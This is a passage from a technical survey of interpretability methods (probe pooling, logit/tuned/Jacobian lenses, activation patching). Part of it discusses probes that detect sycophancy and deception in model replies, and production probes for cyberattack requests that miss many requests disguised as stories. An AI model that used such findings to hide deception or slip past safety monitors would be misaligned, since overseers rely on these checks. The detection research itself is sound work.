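| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.879 | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |
| Deception, AI Liar | 0.959 | 0.992 | 0.818 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| Deception, role play | 0.669 | 0.654 | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 |

Whether a conversation is high-stakes depends on the whole situation, and the probes that used every token did best at detecting this. The sycophancy replies follow a template and usually differ only in the final word, such as whether the assistant says Bishkek is in Germany or Kyrgyzstan. The last token in the mask is the full stop after that word. Averaging mixes that token's state with about ten others that are nearly the same in both classes. The attention probe could learn which tokens to weight, and in one example it put 38 percent of its weight on the answer word.

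The sycophancy figures need some caution because a probe might only be detecting agreement. Bajwa and Poesio made 29 percent of the non-sycophantic training examples replies that agree with a true claim, but they did not test whether the probes could tell this kind of agreement from sycophantic agreement.

For deception, the logistic probe on the last token did clearly worse than the others, possibly because of how the training replies end. They break off mid-sentence, so the probe learned from states in which the model was preparing the next word, but Bajwa and Poesio tested it at the end of complete replies. Most of the other differences on the role-play set are within the margin of error.

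McKenzie and colleagues found the same pattern on high-stakes conversations in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on synthetic texts and tested them on six other datasets. Attention, softmax and the mean did best, with small differences among them, and the last token was consistently poor. The max and the rolling mean did nearly as well as the best rules on a set of medical dialogues, perhaps because particular words reveal the stakes. With little training data, the mean did best, as one would expect, because it has fewer weights to learn.

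For truthfulness and sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker got the opposite result. They used question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and Yelp reviews cut to 120 words. Last-token AUROCs were between 0.957 and 0.983 in their three models. The last token was significantly better in 8 of 12 comparisons with the mean and the max, and never significantly worse. The max scored lower in all six of its comparisons, by 0.043 to 0.101. The mean scored 0.007 to 0.016 lower on truthfulness and slightly, but not significantly, higher on sentiment. Opinions appear throughout a review, which may explain why averaging did no harm there.

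The comparison is weaker evidence against the max than it looks. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a new direction for the mean, but for the max they applied a direction fitted to last-token states to every token, and states in the middle of a text can have different averages and spreads. The result shows that a last-token direction works poorly elsewhere in the text. They say it does not rule out good results from directions fitted to all tokens.

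*The SuperActivator Mechanism* gives the max a better test. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, looked for concepts that occupy part of an image or text, such as an emotion expressed in one passage. They chose the best layer and threshold for every rule separately, and measured F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of detections that are correct. These are the results for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct on three text datasets:

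| Dataset | Random token | Last token | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

Goldberg and colleagues found that the last token was no better for detecting concepts than one chosen at random. In a passage that expresses a concept, many tokens scored no higher than unrelated tokens, but a few, which they call SuperActivators, scored far higher. For most concepts, detection worked best with a threshold that only the top 5 to 10 percent of the concept's own tokens exceeded. A lower threshold let in too many unrelated tokens.

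They also offer an explanation for why the signal becomes concentrated. Consider an attention head that both reads and writes along the concept's direction. If s_i is token i's score, the head changes it to

s_i + λ Σ a_ij s_j, where a_ij is proportional to exp(γ s_i s_j)

Here λ and γ are the strengths of writing and reading. A token that already scores highly puts more of its attention on other high-scoring tokens, and so gains more. For example, if one token out of 100 has a score of 2, another has a score of 1 and the rest are at 0, and both strengths are 1, then after one step the scores are about 2.73, 1.16 and 0.03. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.57, while the gap between the second token and the rest has grown only from 1 to 1.13. After enough steps, attention concentrates on the extreme tokens and the high scores become similar again in relative terms. Goldberg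 and colleagues found heads of roughly this kind for every concept they studied, and removing them shrank the gaps more than removing random heads did. The theory does not explain where the first few high scores come from.

The prompt around a text can also affect which pooling rule is most accurate. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, classified sentences from company reports and news articles by whether they concern environmental, social or governance topics. They pooled hidden states, then combined probes from nearly all layers. The last token gave the best accuracy on the environmental topic and the max on the other two, but the margins were small. With Qwen-3-8B, the last token reached 95.1 percent on the environmental topic and 90.3 percent on the social one, compared with 94.2 and 91.1 percent for the mean and 95.0 and 92.2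 percent for the max.

Hazenoot and colleagues put each sentence in a prompt that asks about the topic and usually ends with a cue such as "Answer:". The last token therefore came from the prompt rather than the sentence, and the last-token probe read the model close to the point where it would answer. This made the probe more sensitive to the prompt's wording. On governance sentences, its accuracy varied by 3 to 5 percentage points across seven prompts, compared with 0.6 to 2.4 for the mean-pooled probe.

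The best pooling rule for detecting a topic may not be the best for measuring how much of a text concerns it. Hazenoot and colleagues built ten-sentence paragraphs with varying numbers of sentences on a topic. The rank correlation between the number of on-topic sentences and the mean-pooled score was 0.82 to 0.93, depending on the model and topic. With the pooling rule that had the best validation accuracy, usually the last token or the max, the correlation was 0.61 to 0.89. The max probably rises little after the first clear example because it uses only the highest token score.

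### Very long prompts

Dilution becomes severe when a short request sits inside a very long text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested the probes on requests placed before, after or among whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

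| Probe | Long attacks missed (%) | Harmless long prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Linear, max of a moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| Attention in training, max in use | 0.0 | 44.0 |
| Attention within rolling windows | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The mean fails because a long prompt dilutes a short request. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt gets 1/9,000 of the weight in the average.

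Attention fails too, which is more surprising because it can learn to ignore irrelevant tokens. It fails because its weights have to sum to 1, so a large number of irrelevant tokens can together take most of the weight. Suppose q·h is higher by 6 at one important token than at all the others, which gives that token about 403 times the weight of any other. It gets 67 percent of the total weight in a text of 200 tokens, but about 0.04 percent in a text of 900,000. In Kramár and colleagues' results on long prompts, this probe missed most attacks and flagged no harmless prompt, which contradicts their description of it as triggering too often.

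Taking the max removes the dilution but makes false positives more likely on long texts, because the highest noise score rises with the number of tokens. With the unit noise from the earlier example, a threshold of 4 would flag fewer than 1 in 100 signal-free texts of 200 tokens, but nearly all those of 900,000. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds without any long prompts, which makes such errors likely. Their version of the max, MultiMax, takes the highest score for each of several learned directions and adds these scores up. A probe trained with MultiMax missed 0.4 percent of long attacks and flagged 7.8 percent of harmless long prompts. A version with 20 directions flagged 82 percent of those harmless prompts.

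The probe they selected computes attention only within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window:

score = largest over t of (Σ a_j v_j) / (Σ a_j), with j running from t−9 to t

Here a_j is the attention weight of token j and v_j is its score. Each token shares attention weight with nine neighbours, however long the prompt is, and averaging within the window dampens isolated spikes. Training ordinary attention on long prompts worked about as well, but made training 22 times as expensive. Better pooling did not help against requests that another model had disguised as part of a story. The selected probe missed 42 percent of them, about the same as ordinary attention.

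### Pooling and the layer curve

Pooling can also change the layer at which information seems to appear. Suppose a clue near the start of a prompt is readable at its own token from layer 6, and attention carries it to the last token at layer 14. A probe that averages all tokens may detect the clue from layer 6, while a last-token probe finds nothing until layer 14. Both results are accurate, but only the last-token probe shows when the clue reaches the position that produces the answer.

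Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) saw signs of this in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, which compared rhetorical questions with sincere ones. They tested Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B on 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit, each with some context. In early layers, a probe based on the difference of class means did about as well on the average over tokens as on the last token, with an AUROC of roughly 0.60 to 0.65. In deeper layers, it generally did better on the last token, reaching about 0.8. Yao and colleagues suggest that averaging makes context available early, before attention has gathered it at the last token. In later layers, the average still includes many tokens that carry little information about whether a question is rhetorical.

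Averaging only the last five or ten tokens, or only the question's tokens, often worked about as well as using the last token alone on the Twitter data. On the longer Reddit texts, these alternatives were less stable and often worse.

The same cause may partly explain the early peaks that Batra and colleagues found in 61 percent of curves based on all-token averages. A fair comparison of pooling rules therefore requires choosing a layer separately for each rule. Bajwa and Poesio used a mean-pooled probe to choose one layer per behaviour and evaluated every rule at that layer, which may have put their last-token probes at a disadvantage.

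Pooling also makes it harder to follow a probe with an intervention. Activation patching needs a particular cell of the grid, but a mean-pooled score depends equally on every cell in a row. Max pooling picks out one token, but that token can vary across texts and layers. Attention weights show which tokens the probe relies on, but the model may rely on others. Steering often changes many positions at once, but it still has to fit the pooling rule. Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with their last-token directions, partly because they steered at every position and had measured those directions at only one. A researcher who plans to patch should therefore also train probes at single positions that exist in every prompt, such as the final colon or the line break after the last answer option.

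## Ranking words and concepts layer by layer

A probe can find only the property that its labels describe, but a lens needs no labels because it ranks every token in the vocabulary. A researcher can then see which words rank highest at each layer. The drawback is that every lens has to replace the layers above the one it is applied to with something else.

### Three lenses in one notation

Fix one position. Write h_l for its hidden state after layer l, h_L for its state after the last layer, W_U for the unembedding matrix and norm for the final normalisation. The model's own prediction is softmax(W_U norm(h_L)). A lens keeps the last steps of the calculation but replaces h_L with something it can compute from h_l alone:

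| Lens | Replacement for h_L | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | h_l | softmax(W_U norm(h_l)) |
| Tuned lens | A_l h_l + b_l | softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l)) |
| Jacobian lens | J_l h_l | softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l)) |

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, ignores what the later layers add. It needs no fitting, but it works only if layer l stores a concept along the same direction as the last layer. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that only the last layers have to line up with W_U, and earlier layers can rotate, amplify and mix the information.

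For example, suppose the hidden width is 2, the unembedding vector for "spider" is (1, 0), the one for "table" is (0, 1), and the later layers together swap the two coordinates. A state of (0.2, 1) becomes (1, 0.2) at the final layer, so the model outputs "spider", but the logit lens applied to (0.2, 1) ranks "table" first. A matrix that swaps the coordinates before unembedding would make the lens rank "spider" first.

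The other two lenses supply such a matrix for each layer. Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. Its matrix A_l and vector b_l are trained on many texts to make the readout match the model's final output as closely as possible. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its matrix J_l comes from the model's derivatives instead of from training. If J_l is the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens becomes the logit lens. The tuned lens also becomes the logit lens if A_l = I and b_l = 0.

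### How to compute the Jacobian

Suppose a researcher changes one coordinate of the state at layer l and position t very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the last state at position t and, through attention, at later positions t′ as well. The Jacobian ∂h_(L,t′)/∂h_(l,t) is a d × d matrix that records these effects. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i at the top per unit of change in coordinate j at layer l. The lens uses an average:

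J_l = average of ∂h_(L,t′)/∂h_(l,t) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

To compute the matrix, the researcher runs a prompt through the model and stores all the hidden states. They then sum coordinate i of the last state over all positions and use backpropagation to find how that sum depends on every stored state. Averaging the result over positions gives row i of the matrix for all layers at once. The researcher repeats this for each of the d coordinates, then averages over prompts. With a hidden width of 4,096 and 1,000 prompts, this takes about 4.1 million backward passes, though many of them can run together. After that, reading a state takes only one extra matrix multiplication.

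Gurnee and colleagues built their lens from 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, though a version built from ten texts already beat the other two lenses on their tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured effects on the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the word lists.

Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the published code adds up the effects on later positions, whereas the formula averages them. If all texts have the same length and all pairs of positions count equally, the two versions differ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation step removes, so the ranks stay the same. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each text, where hidden states have unusual statistics.

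Averaging over prompts matters more, because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how it uses the concept in that prompt. If the prompt asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, pushing the state towards "spider" should mainly raise the score of "8". In a text about a zoo, the same push might raise "spider" or "web". Averaging over many unrelated texts cancels effects that depend on one context and keeps those that recur. As a result, J_l will miss any unusual way the model uses a direction in a particular prompt. The lens also applies J_l to the whole state, although derivatives describe only small changes.

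### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

Gurnee and colleagues argue that training a lens to match the final output defeats the purpose of using it to see intermediate steps. The tuned lens learns correlations, so if an early state makes a certain answer likely, the lens can show that answer before the model has computed it.

Suppose one coordinate, m, is 1 when the prompt implies the planet Mars and 0 otherwise. The later layers add m to the score for "Mars", and they add 3 to the score for "red" whenever m is above 0.5. Over many texts, m = 1 always goes with a final score of 3 for "red", so a map fitted to the output multiplies m by 3 to predict that score and ranks "red" above "Mars". The derivatives rank "Mars" above "red", because a tiny change to m from 0 or 1 never crosses the threshold, which makes the derivative 0 for "red" and 1 for "Mars". Real layers respond more smoothly, so the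 Jacobian lens will also give some weight to the answer, which here is "red".

Gurnee and colleagues saw this pattern on a prompt whose answer is "red", with "Mars" as an intermediate step. The Jacobian lens ranked "color" first, then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 percent of the way through the layers. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and nearly all the lens's advantage in predicting the output came from b_l. Since b_l is the same for every input, the lens was mostly predicting common tokens in those layers.

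They also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did in all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. The tuned lens did worst, and it found almost nothing in the two sets where the reading position was a full stop or a line break, because the next token there reveals little about the concept. The researchers chose only single-token concepts, so these scores probably overstate how often any lens would find an intermediate step in ordinary text.

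The order was nearly reversed for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens in most layers. The tuned lens is therefore the better choice for finding how early the output becomes predictable, and the Jacobian lens is better for finding steps on the way to the answer.

### From scores to a rank trajectory

The rank of token v at layer l is one plus the number of tokens that score higher:

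rank_l(v) = 1 + (number of tokens u with score_l(u) > score_l(v))

To build a rank trajectory, a researcher picks a position and some tokens to follow, applies the lens at every layer and plots each token's rank against depth. Softmax preserves order, so the logits are enough. Here are invented scores for the corn prompt, as if the vocabulary had only three tokens:

| Token | Layer 12 | Layer 20 | Layer 28 |
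|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| "A" | 0.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| "the" | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The trajectory of "yellow" is 2, 1, 2 and that of "A" is 3, 2, 1. This would suggest that the model picks the colour first and its letter afterwards.

It is best to choose the tokens before looking at the results, because the ten highest tokens at 32 layers and 50 positions make 16,000 entries, and some of them will fit almost any explanation. Tracking a few unrelated words of similar frequency gives a baseline. Spelling variants also need attention, because "yellow" is usually a different token when it has a leading space or a capital letter.

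### Following a calculation: (4 + 17) * 2 + 7

The clearest published trajectory comes from an arithmetic prompt. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the text "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completes with 49. The calculation passes through 21 and 42, and the model writes down neither. The researchers followed all three numbers at the last position with the Jacobian lens. They give layers as percentages of depth:

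| Number | Step | When it ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 4 + 17 | around layer 71 |
| 42 | 21 × 2 | around layer 79 |
| 49 | 42 + 7 | in the last few layers |

None of the three appears in the lens in the first third of the layers. They then rise in rank together, perhaps because they are all plausible numbers in this context, and separate only near layer 71. Because they start rising together, the evidence for a step-by-step calculation is the order in which they reach the top.

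A patching test supports this order. To replace the first sum, 21, with another value, the researchers averaged the hidden states of many prompts with that value, subtracted the average for prompts with 21, and added the difference to the state at one layer. If the new value is 30, for example, the answer should change to 30 × 2 + 7 = 67. The patch for 21 changed the answer around layer 71 and had no effect much earlier or later. The patch for 42 worked around layer 79, and the patch for 49 only in the last few layers. The patches do not use the lens, so their agreement with it is unlikely to be an artefact of the lens.

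The depths are approximate because the researchers read only 25 evenly spaced layers, about 4 percentage points apart. The peaks for 21 and 42 are just two readings apart.

The trajectory also leaves out much of the calculation. In a related analysis of the same prompt in Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed the concept "doubled" but never the number 2, which suggests that the model had merged "times" and "2" into one operation. A researcher who followed only the token "2" would have missed the doubling. The number 21 appeared already computed, and replacing the lens's representations of 4 or 17 with those of other numbers had almost no effect on the answer, so the first addition seems to happen in a form that the lens does not detect.

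### Building a map of concepts

A researcher can rank a fixed list of concepts at each layer and keep the highest, instead of following words chosen in advance. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) does this to find where a wrong answer takes over, using the model's entire vocabulary as the list. It scores each token by the dot product of its unembedding vector with the hidden state at the last position, which is the logit lens without normalisation. It then keeps the top K tokens, joins neighbouring word fragments into whole words, and treats each word as a node in a graph.

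In one example, the word "river" in the prompt makes clear that "bank" means a riverbank, but Qwen3-0.6B answers as if it meant a financial bank. At layer 15, the graph centres on words such as "river" and "water". By layers 23 and 27, it centres on "money" and "finance" instead.

To summarise the change, Bhatia and colleagues divide the retrieved concepts into those that fit the intended meaning and those that fit the rival one. For each concept they take the cosine between the hidden state and its unembedding vector, ignoring the sign. Their contextual alignment score is the share of the total that belongs to the intended meaning:

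score = (sum over intended concepts) / (sum over all retrieved concepts)

If "river" has a cosine of 0.3, "water" 0.2 and "money" 0.1, the score is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Onset is the layer where the score starts a lasting decline, inversion is the first layer where it drops below 0.8, and commitment is the layer from which it stays low. The name "inversion" is misleading, because at a score just under 0.8, nearly four fifths of the alignment is still with the right meaning.

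The score at the last layer correlated at −0.863 with the rate of wrong answers. A strong correlation is unsurprising there, since the last layer's state directly produces the answer. Computing the score also requires knowing the intended meaning beforehand, so it can locate a known error but cannot flag an unknown one. Bhatia and colleagues chose K so that the retrieved concepts would include both the right answer and its rival, so the presence of two competing groups is partly a result of that choice.

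The arrows in the graph need even more caution. To draw an arrow from concept v to concept w, Bhatia and colleagues find the prompt token whose state at that layer scores highest for v. They replace this token with an unrelated one, run the model again and measure how far the probability of w falls. If it falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the arrow has a weight of 0.4. This measures the causal effect of the token, not of concept v. Two concepts that score highest at the same token therefore get identical arrows to w, even if the model uses only one of them. To test the concepts themselves, a researcher would have to change the hidden state.

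Bhatia and colleagues had a language model rate explanations from ten methods for faithfulness, using prompts in which a small cue determines the meaning. Their own method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.59 for causal tracing and 0.49 for the plain logit lens. The rating model was given the prompt, the answers and a written explanation, so these ratings mostly show that the method's maps lead to convincing explanations of which cue mattered.

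### The Hard Decision Layer

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) use trajectories of answer letters to propose that each model has one fixed layer where it commits to an answer. They tested four instruction-tuned models on 100 random questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. They cut every question to four options, applied the logit lens at the last position of the prompt, and ranked the four letters against one another.

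Let r(l) be the average rank at layer l of the letter that the model ends up choosing. It is 1 at the last layer by definition, and would be about 2.5 if the order were random. The Hard Decision Layer is where this average falls the most:

Hard Decision Layer = the l that maximises r(l−1) − r(l)

The equation printed in the paper, r(l) − r(l−1), has the opposite sign and would select the largest rise. The definition in the text and the results both match the largest fall.

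In Qwen3-4B, this is layer 25 of 36 for every dataset. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the average rank drops from 2.42 to 1.01 there, and the accuracy of the top-ranked letter rises from 0.26 to 0.87. The final accuracy is 0.86. The other models changed less abruptly:

| Model | Decision layer on three datasets | Decision layer on SuperGPQA | CommonsenseQA accuracy before | CommonsenseQA accuracy after | Final accuracy |
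|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 25 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 23 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 33 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The paper defines "before" and "after" inconsistently. One table caption describes averages over all layers before the decision layer and over all layers from it onward. Another describes the single layers on either side of the jump. Yet both tables contain the same figures for Qwen on the QASC dataset, and Qwen's jump is large under either definition.

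Any curve that falls from about 2.5 to 1 must have its largest fall at some layer, so finding such a layer in every model proves little. A steep fall that always occurs at the same layer would count as evidence. Qwen meets both conditions, but Llama does not. On the dataset MMLU-Pro, Llama's eventual answer still has an average rank of 1.97 at the supposed decision layer, so most questions are far from settled there. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Llama's decision layer moves from 18 to 23, then back to 18 after fine-tuning on such questions. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal nevertheless call the layer fixed and unaffected by fine-tuning.

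The study also follows only the letters, and a model may reach its answer before linking it to a letter, as Wong and colleagues' probes suggested. The Hard Decision Layer could therefore be where the letter becomes readable. Changing the labels gives some support for this. When the options were numbered i to iv, Qwen's accuracy on QASC was only 0.57 after layer 25 and rose to 0.77 by the end. With letters, it was 0.70 after layer 25 and 0.72 at the end. The questions were the same, so the labels must account for the slower rise.

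Another possibility is that the logit lens fails below the decision layer. An accuracy near 25 percent means that the lens's ranking of the letters is uninformative there, but other methods might still find the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found that in Claude models the logit lens began to show useful intermediate concepts only at about 62 percent of depth. The four decision layers lie between 56 and 80 percent, though the comparison is loose because the models differ. Rerunning the experiment with a tuned lens, or with a probe at each layer, would be a simple check. Accuracy before the decision layer was also above chance in some conditions, at 45 percent for Mistral on CommonsenseQA and 43 percent for Llama on QASC with digits as labels.

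Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal vary the labels, the number of options and the model's training, then read the layers again. This tests how stable the pattern is, but because they do not intervene on any hidden state, it cannot show that the model makes its choice at layer 25. Patching could show this. If the decision is complete at layer 25, replacing the last position's state at that layer with the state from another question should make the model give that other question's answer.

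They also suggest removing the layers after the decision layer to save computation. The logit lens already tests this, because reading layer l with the final normalisation and unembedding gives the same output as deleting every layer above it. On CommonsenseQA, removing those layers would not reduce Qwen's accuracy, but it would lower Llama's from 0.80 to about 0.63.

### What a lens can miss

A lens can show only tokens in the model's vocabulary, so a word that isn't a single token may appear as a fragment. In one Claude transcript about blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed only "black", and for photosynthesis it showed "phot". Models that split numbers into digits have no token for 21, so the arithmetic trajectory would not work for them in its present form.

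Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they collected passages that lead up to it, averaged the model's final states and applied a statistical correction to get the word's direction. On prompts with intermediates of one to four tokens, the template lens found long words about as often as short ones, while the Jacobian lens did sharply worse as word length increased. But the template lens sometimes picks out the answer instead of the intermediate, as the tuned lens does, because it is built from states in which the model is about to output the word.

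Even a good word list does not show how its concepts fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a state that represents a spider's eight legs, or from one that represents eight spiders. Some lists make no sense, and researchers cannot yet tell whether these are noise or concepts without a one-word name. Ayonrinde and Lindsey designed the J++-lens to reduce the noise. It groups hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each and gives more weight to clusters that reveal known intermediate steps on labelled tasks. When Petrowitsch and colleagues audited fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B, they got better results with it than with the ordinary Jacobian lens, which tended to raise the same unrelated tokens in many layers. Because its weights depend on labelled tasks, however, the J++-lens partly reflects what researchers expect to find.

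The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. Either those layers hold nothing that the model could put into words, or they hold such content in a form that the lens cannot read. Early layers do hold some information, since Li and Subramani's probes could read the dictionary forms of words there. If the lens doesn't find a concept at the start of a trajectory, that is therefore no evidence that the concept is missing from those layers.

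*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) found the same gap in later layers between what a probe can decode and what the Jacobian lens shows. Mazaheri gave Qwen3.6-27B passages in various languages and changed only the instruction that followed. The language's name ranked higher in the lens when the task required the model to work out the language and use it than in a control task that did not. Yet a single linear probe, with the same weights for all tasks, identified the language in 57.5 percent of control cases. Chance was 5 percent, and the same procedure with shuffled labels reached at most 9 percent.

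### Replications on GPT-2 and Qwen

Attempts to reproduce the Jacobian lens outside Anthropic have had mixed results. On GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, the lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium, it ranked the token higher at only one of 23 layers, by a negligible margin. Fitting the lens on 150 texts instead of 30 did not help. Skipping the first 32 positions of each text improved the typical rank in GPT-2 small's early layers about twentyfold, but the logit lens still ranked the token much higher.

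On Qwen3.6-27B, by contrast, several of the original experiments replicated with a lens fitted on just 25 texts. Mazaheri then used a published lens for the same model and lenses for four other models. Two of those four models came from other developers, and he fitted their lenses himself. In all four models where he made the comparison, a language's name ranked higher when the model had to infer the language than when the prompt supplied a value to work with.

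These results conflict less than they seem to. The GPT-2 test mainly measured next-token prediction, and the Jacobian lens was the weakest of the three at that in Claude models too. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The Jacobian lens also did worse on the five tokens after the next one, which is harder to explain because J_l averages over effects on later positions. The test included no prompts with hidden intermediate steps, so it doesn't show whether the lens can find such steps in small models. So far, the evidence in the lens's favour comes from larger models.

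### How the choice of rank measure moves the peak

Even with the model, prompt and lens fixed, the layer where a concept seems to peak depends on how the researcher expresses its rank. Let n be the number of tokens that score above the concept and V the size of the vocabulary. Mazaheri compared two measures:

percentile rank = 1 − n/(V − 1)

log rank = −log₁₀(1 + n)

Qwen3.6-27B has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, which makes the two behave very differently:

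| Change in rank | Gain in percentile rank | Gain in log rank |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 50,000 | 0.201 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.004 | 3.00 |
| 25 to 1 | 0.0001 | 1.40 |

Percentile rank changes mostly while a concept climbs through the bulk of the vocabulary, and hardly changes once the concept is near the top, where a person reading the list would first notice it. Log rank changes mostly near the top. When Mazaheri compared the task that used the passage's language with the control, the difference in percentile rank was greatest at layer 26 of 64, and the difference in log rank at layer 41. His patching experiments placed the main effect near layer 39, which agrees with log rank.

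Both measures are valid, but a claim that a concept "appears at layer 26" is hard to interpret unless it names the measure used. A rank within a short list is also hard to interpret, because a letter that ranks first among the four options in the Hard Decision Layer study could still rank near the bottom of the full vocabulary.

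## Swapping hidden states to find where a decision is made

Activation patching tests whether later layers use what a hidden state contains, which probes and lenses cannot show. It does this by copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another.

### The procedure

For the corn prompt, a sweep over the whole grid would go like this:

1. Choose a second prompt that leads to a different answer and has the same number of tokens. Swapping "yellow" and "grey" in the options moves the right answer from A to B.
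2. Run the model on this second prompt, the donor, and store its hidden states.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, but overwrite the state at one site, such as layer 20 at the final colon, with the donor's state from the same site. The model computes everything above it as usual.
4. Measure the output with a metric chosen in advance, such as the logit of A minus the logit of B.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every layer and position, then average over many pairs of prompts.

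With 32 layers and 50 tokens, this takes 1,600 patched runs for each pair, so most studies patch only a few positions.

The two prompts have to line up. If they don't, the patch puts the state for one word where another should be, and the output may change only because the input no longer makes sense. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) used pairs that are identical except in one short span. Their prompts label sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar", and the model must infer from the examples which label goes with which kind of sentence. For less regular prompts, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) matches section markers and interpolates between them.

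Raw changes in a metric are hard to compare across prompts, so researchers often rescale them:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The clean run shows the behaviour of interest, and the corrupted run has an altered input that destroys it. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted one. If copying one clean state into the corrupted run raises the difference to 2, the recovery is (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. Recovery can also be below 0 or above 1.

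The recovery ratio becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs give nearly the same probability. If the clean probability is 0.06 and the corrupted probability is 0.05, a patched probability of 0.08 gives a recovery of 3. For this reason, Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, left out facts with a clean probability below 0.1 when they compared models at equal confidence.

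### Restoring, damaging and choosing a site

A researcher can copy a clean state into the corrupted run to see what restores the answer, or a corrupted state into the clean run to see what breaks it. *Causal Interventions*, a set of online notes, warns that the two can disagree. Its example is the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Suppose two attention heads carry the name to the last position:

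| How the model uses the heads | Restore only head 1 | Damage only head 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | The answer returns | The answer survives |
| It needs both heads | The answer stays wrong | The answer breaks |

Restoring finds states that are sufficient in an otherwise corrupted run, while damaging finds states that the model needs. A researcher who damages heads one at a time would miss both heads in the first row, but damaging them together would reveal them. For this reason, *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) defines a patched run so that it can include any list of sites. Other components also sometimes contribute more when one is removed, so a small drop does not prove that the removed component was unimportant.

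The result of a patch depends on its site as well as its direction. Patching the residual stream replaces the contributions of all earlier layers, whereas patching an attention or MLP output replaces only that component's contribution. Residual patches therefore tend to have large effects, but they don't show which component supplied the information.

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) studied whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow the text in its prompt or its own prior knowledge. Patching the residual stream showed only that this intent had switched after layer 16. Other experiments found that attention in layers 13 to 16 brings the intent in. Patching single components is more specific, but each one usually adds too little to change an answer. Park and Jo therefore restored attention or MLP outputs in windows of ten neighbouring layers, which gives a stronger effect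 but a less precise location.

Path patching narrows the test to one route by replacing a component's output only in the input to a chosen later component. Everything else receives the original output. Gao and Gao cut connections in a similar way and found that about 60 percent of one change in the answer passed through a group of about ninety attention heads.

Attribution patching replaces the sweep with an estimate:

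estimated effect = (donor state − current state) · (gradient of the metric with respect to the current state)

If the current state is (2, 1), the donor state is (3, 3) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the estimate is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × (−0.2) = 0.1. One run on each prompt and one backward pass give estimates for all 1,600 sites. The estimate is a linear approximation, so it can be badly wrong when the two states are far apart. Researchers usually confirm the most important sites with real patches.

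### Causal tracing of facts

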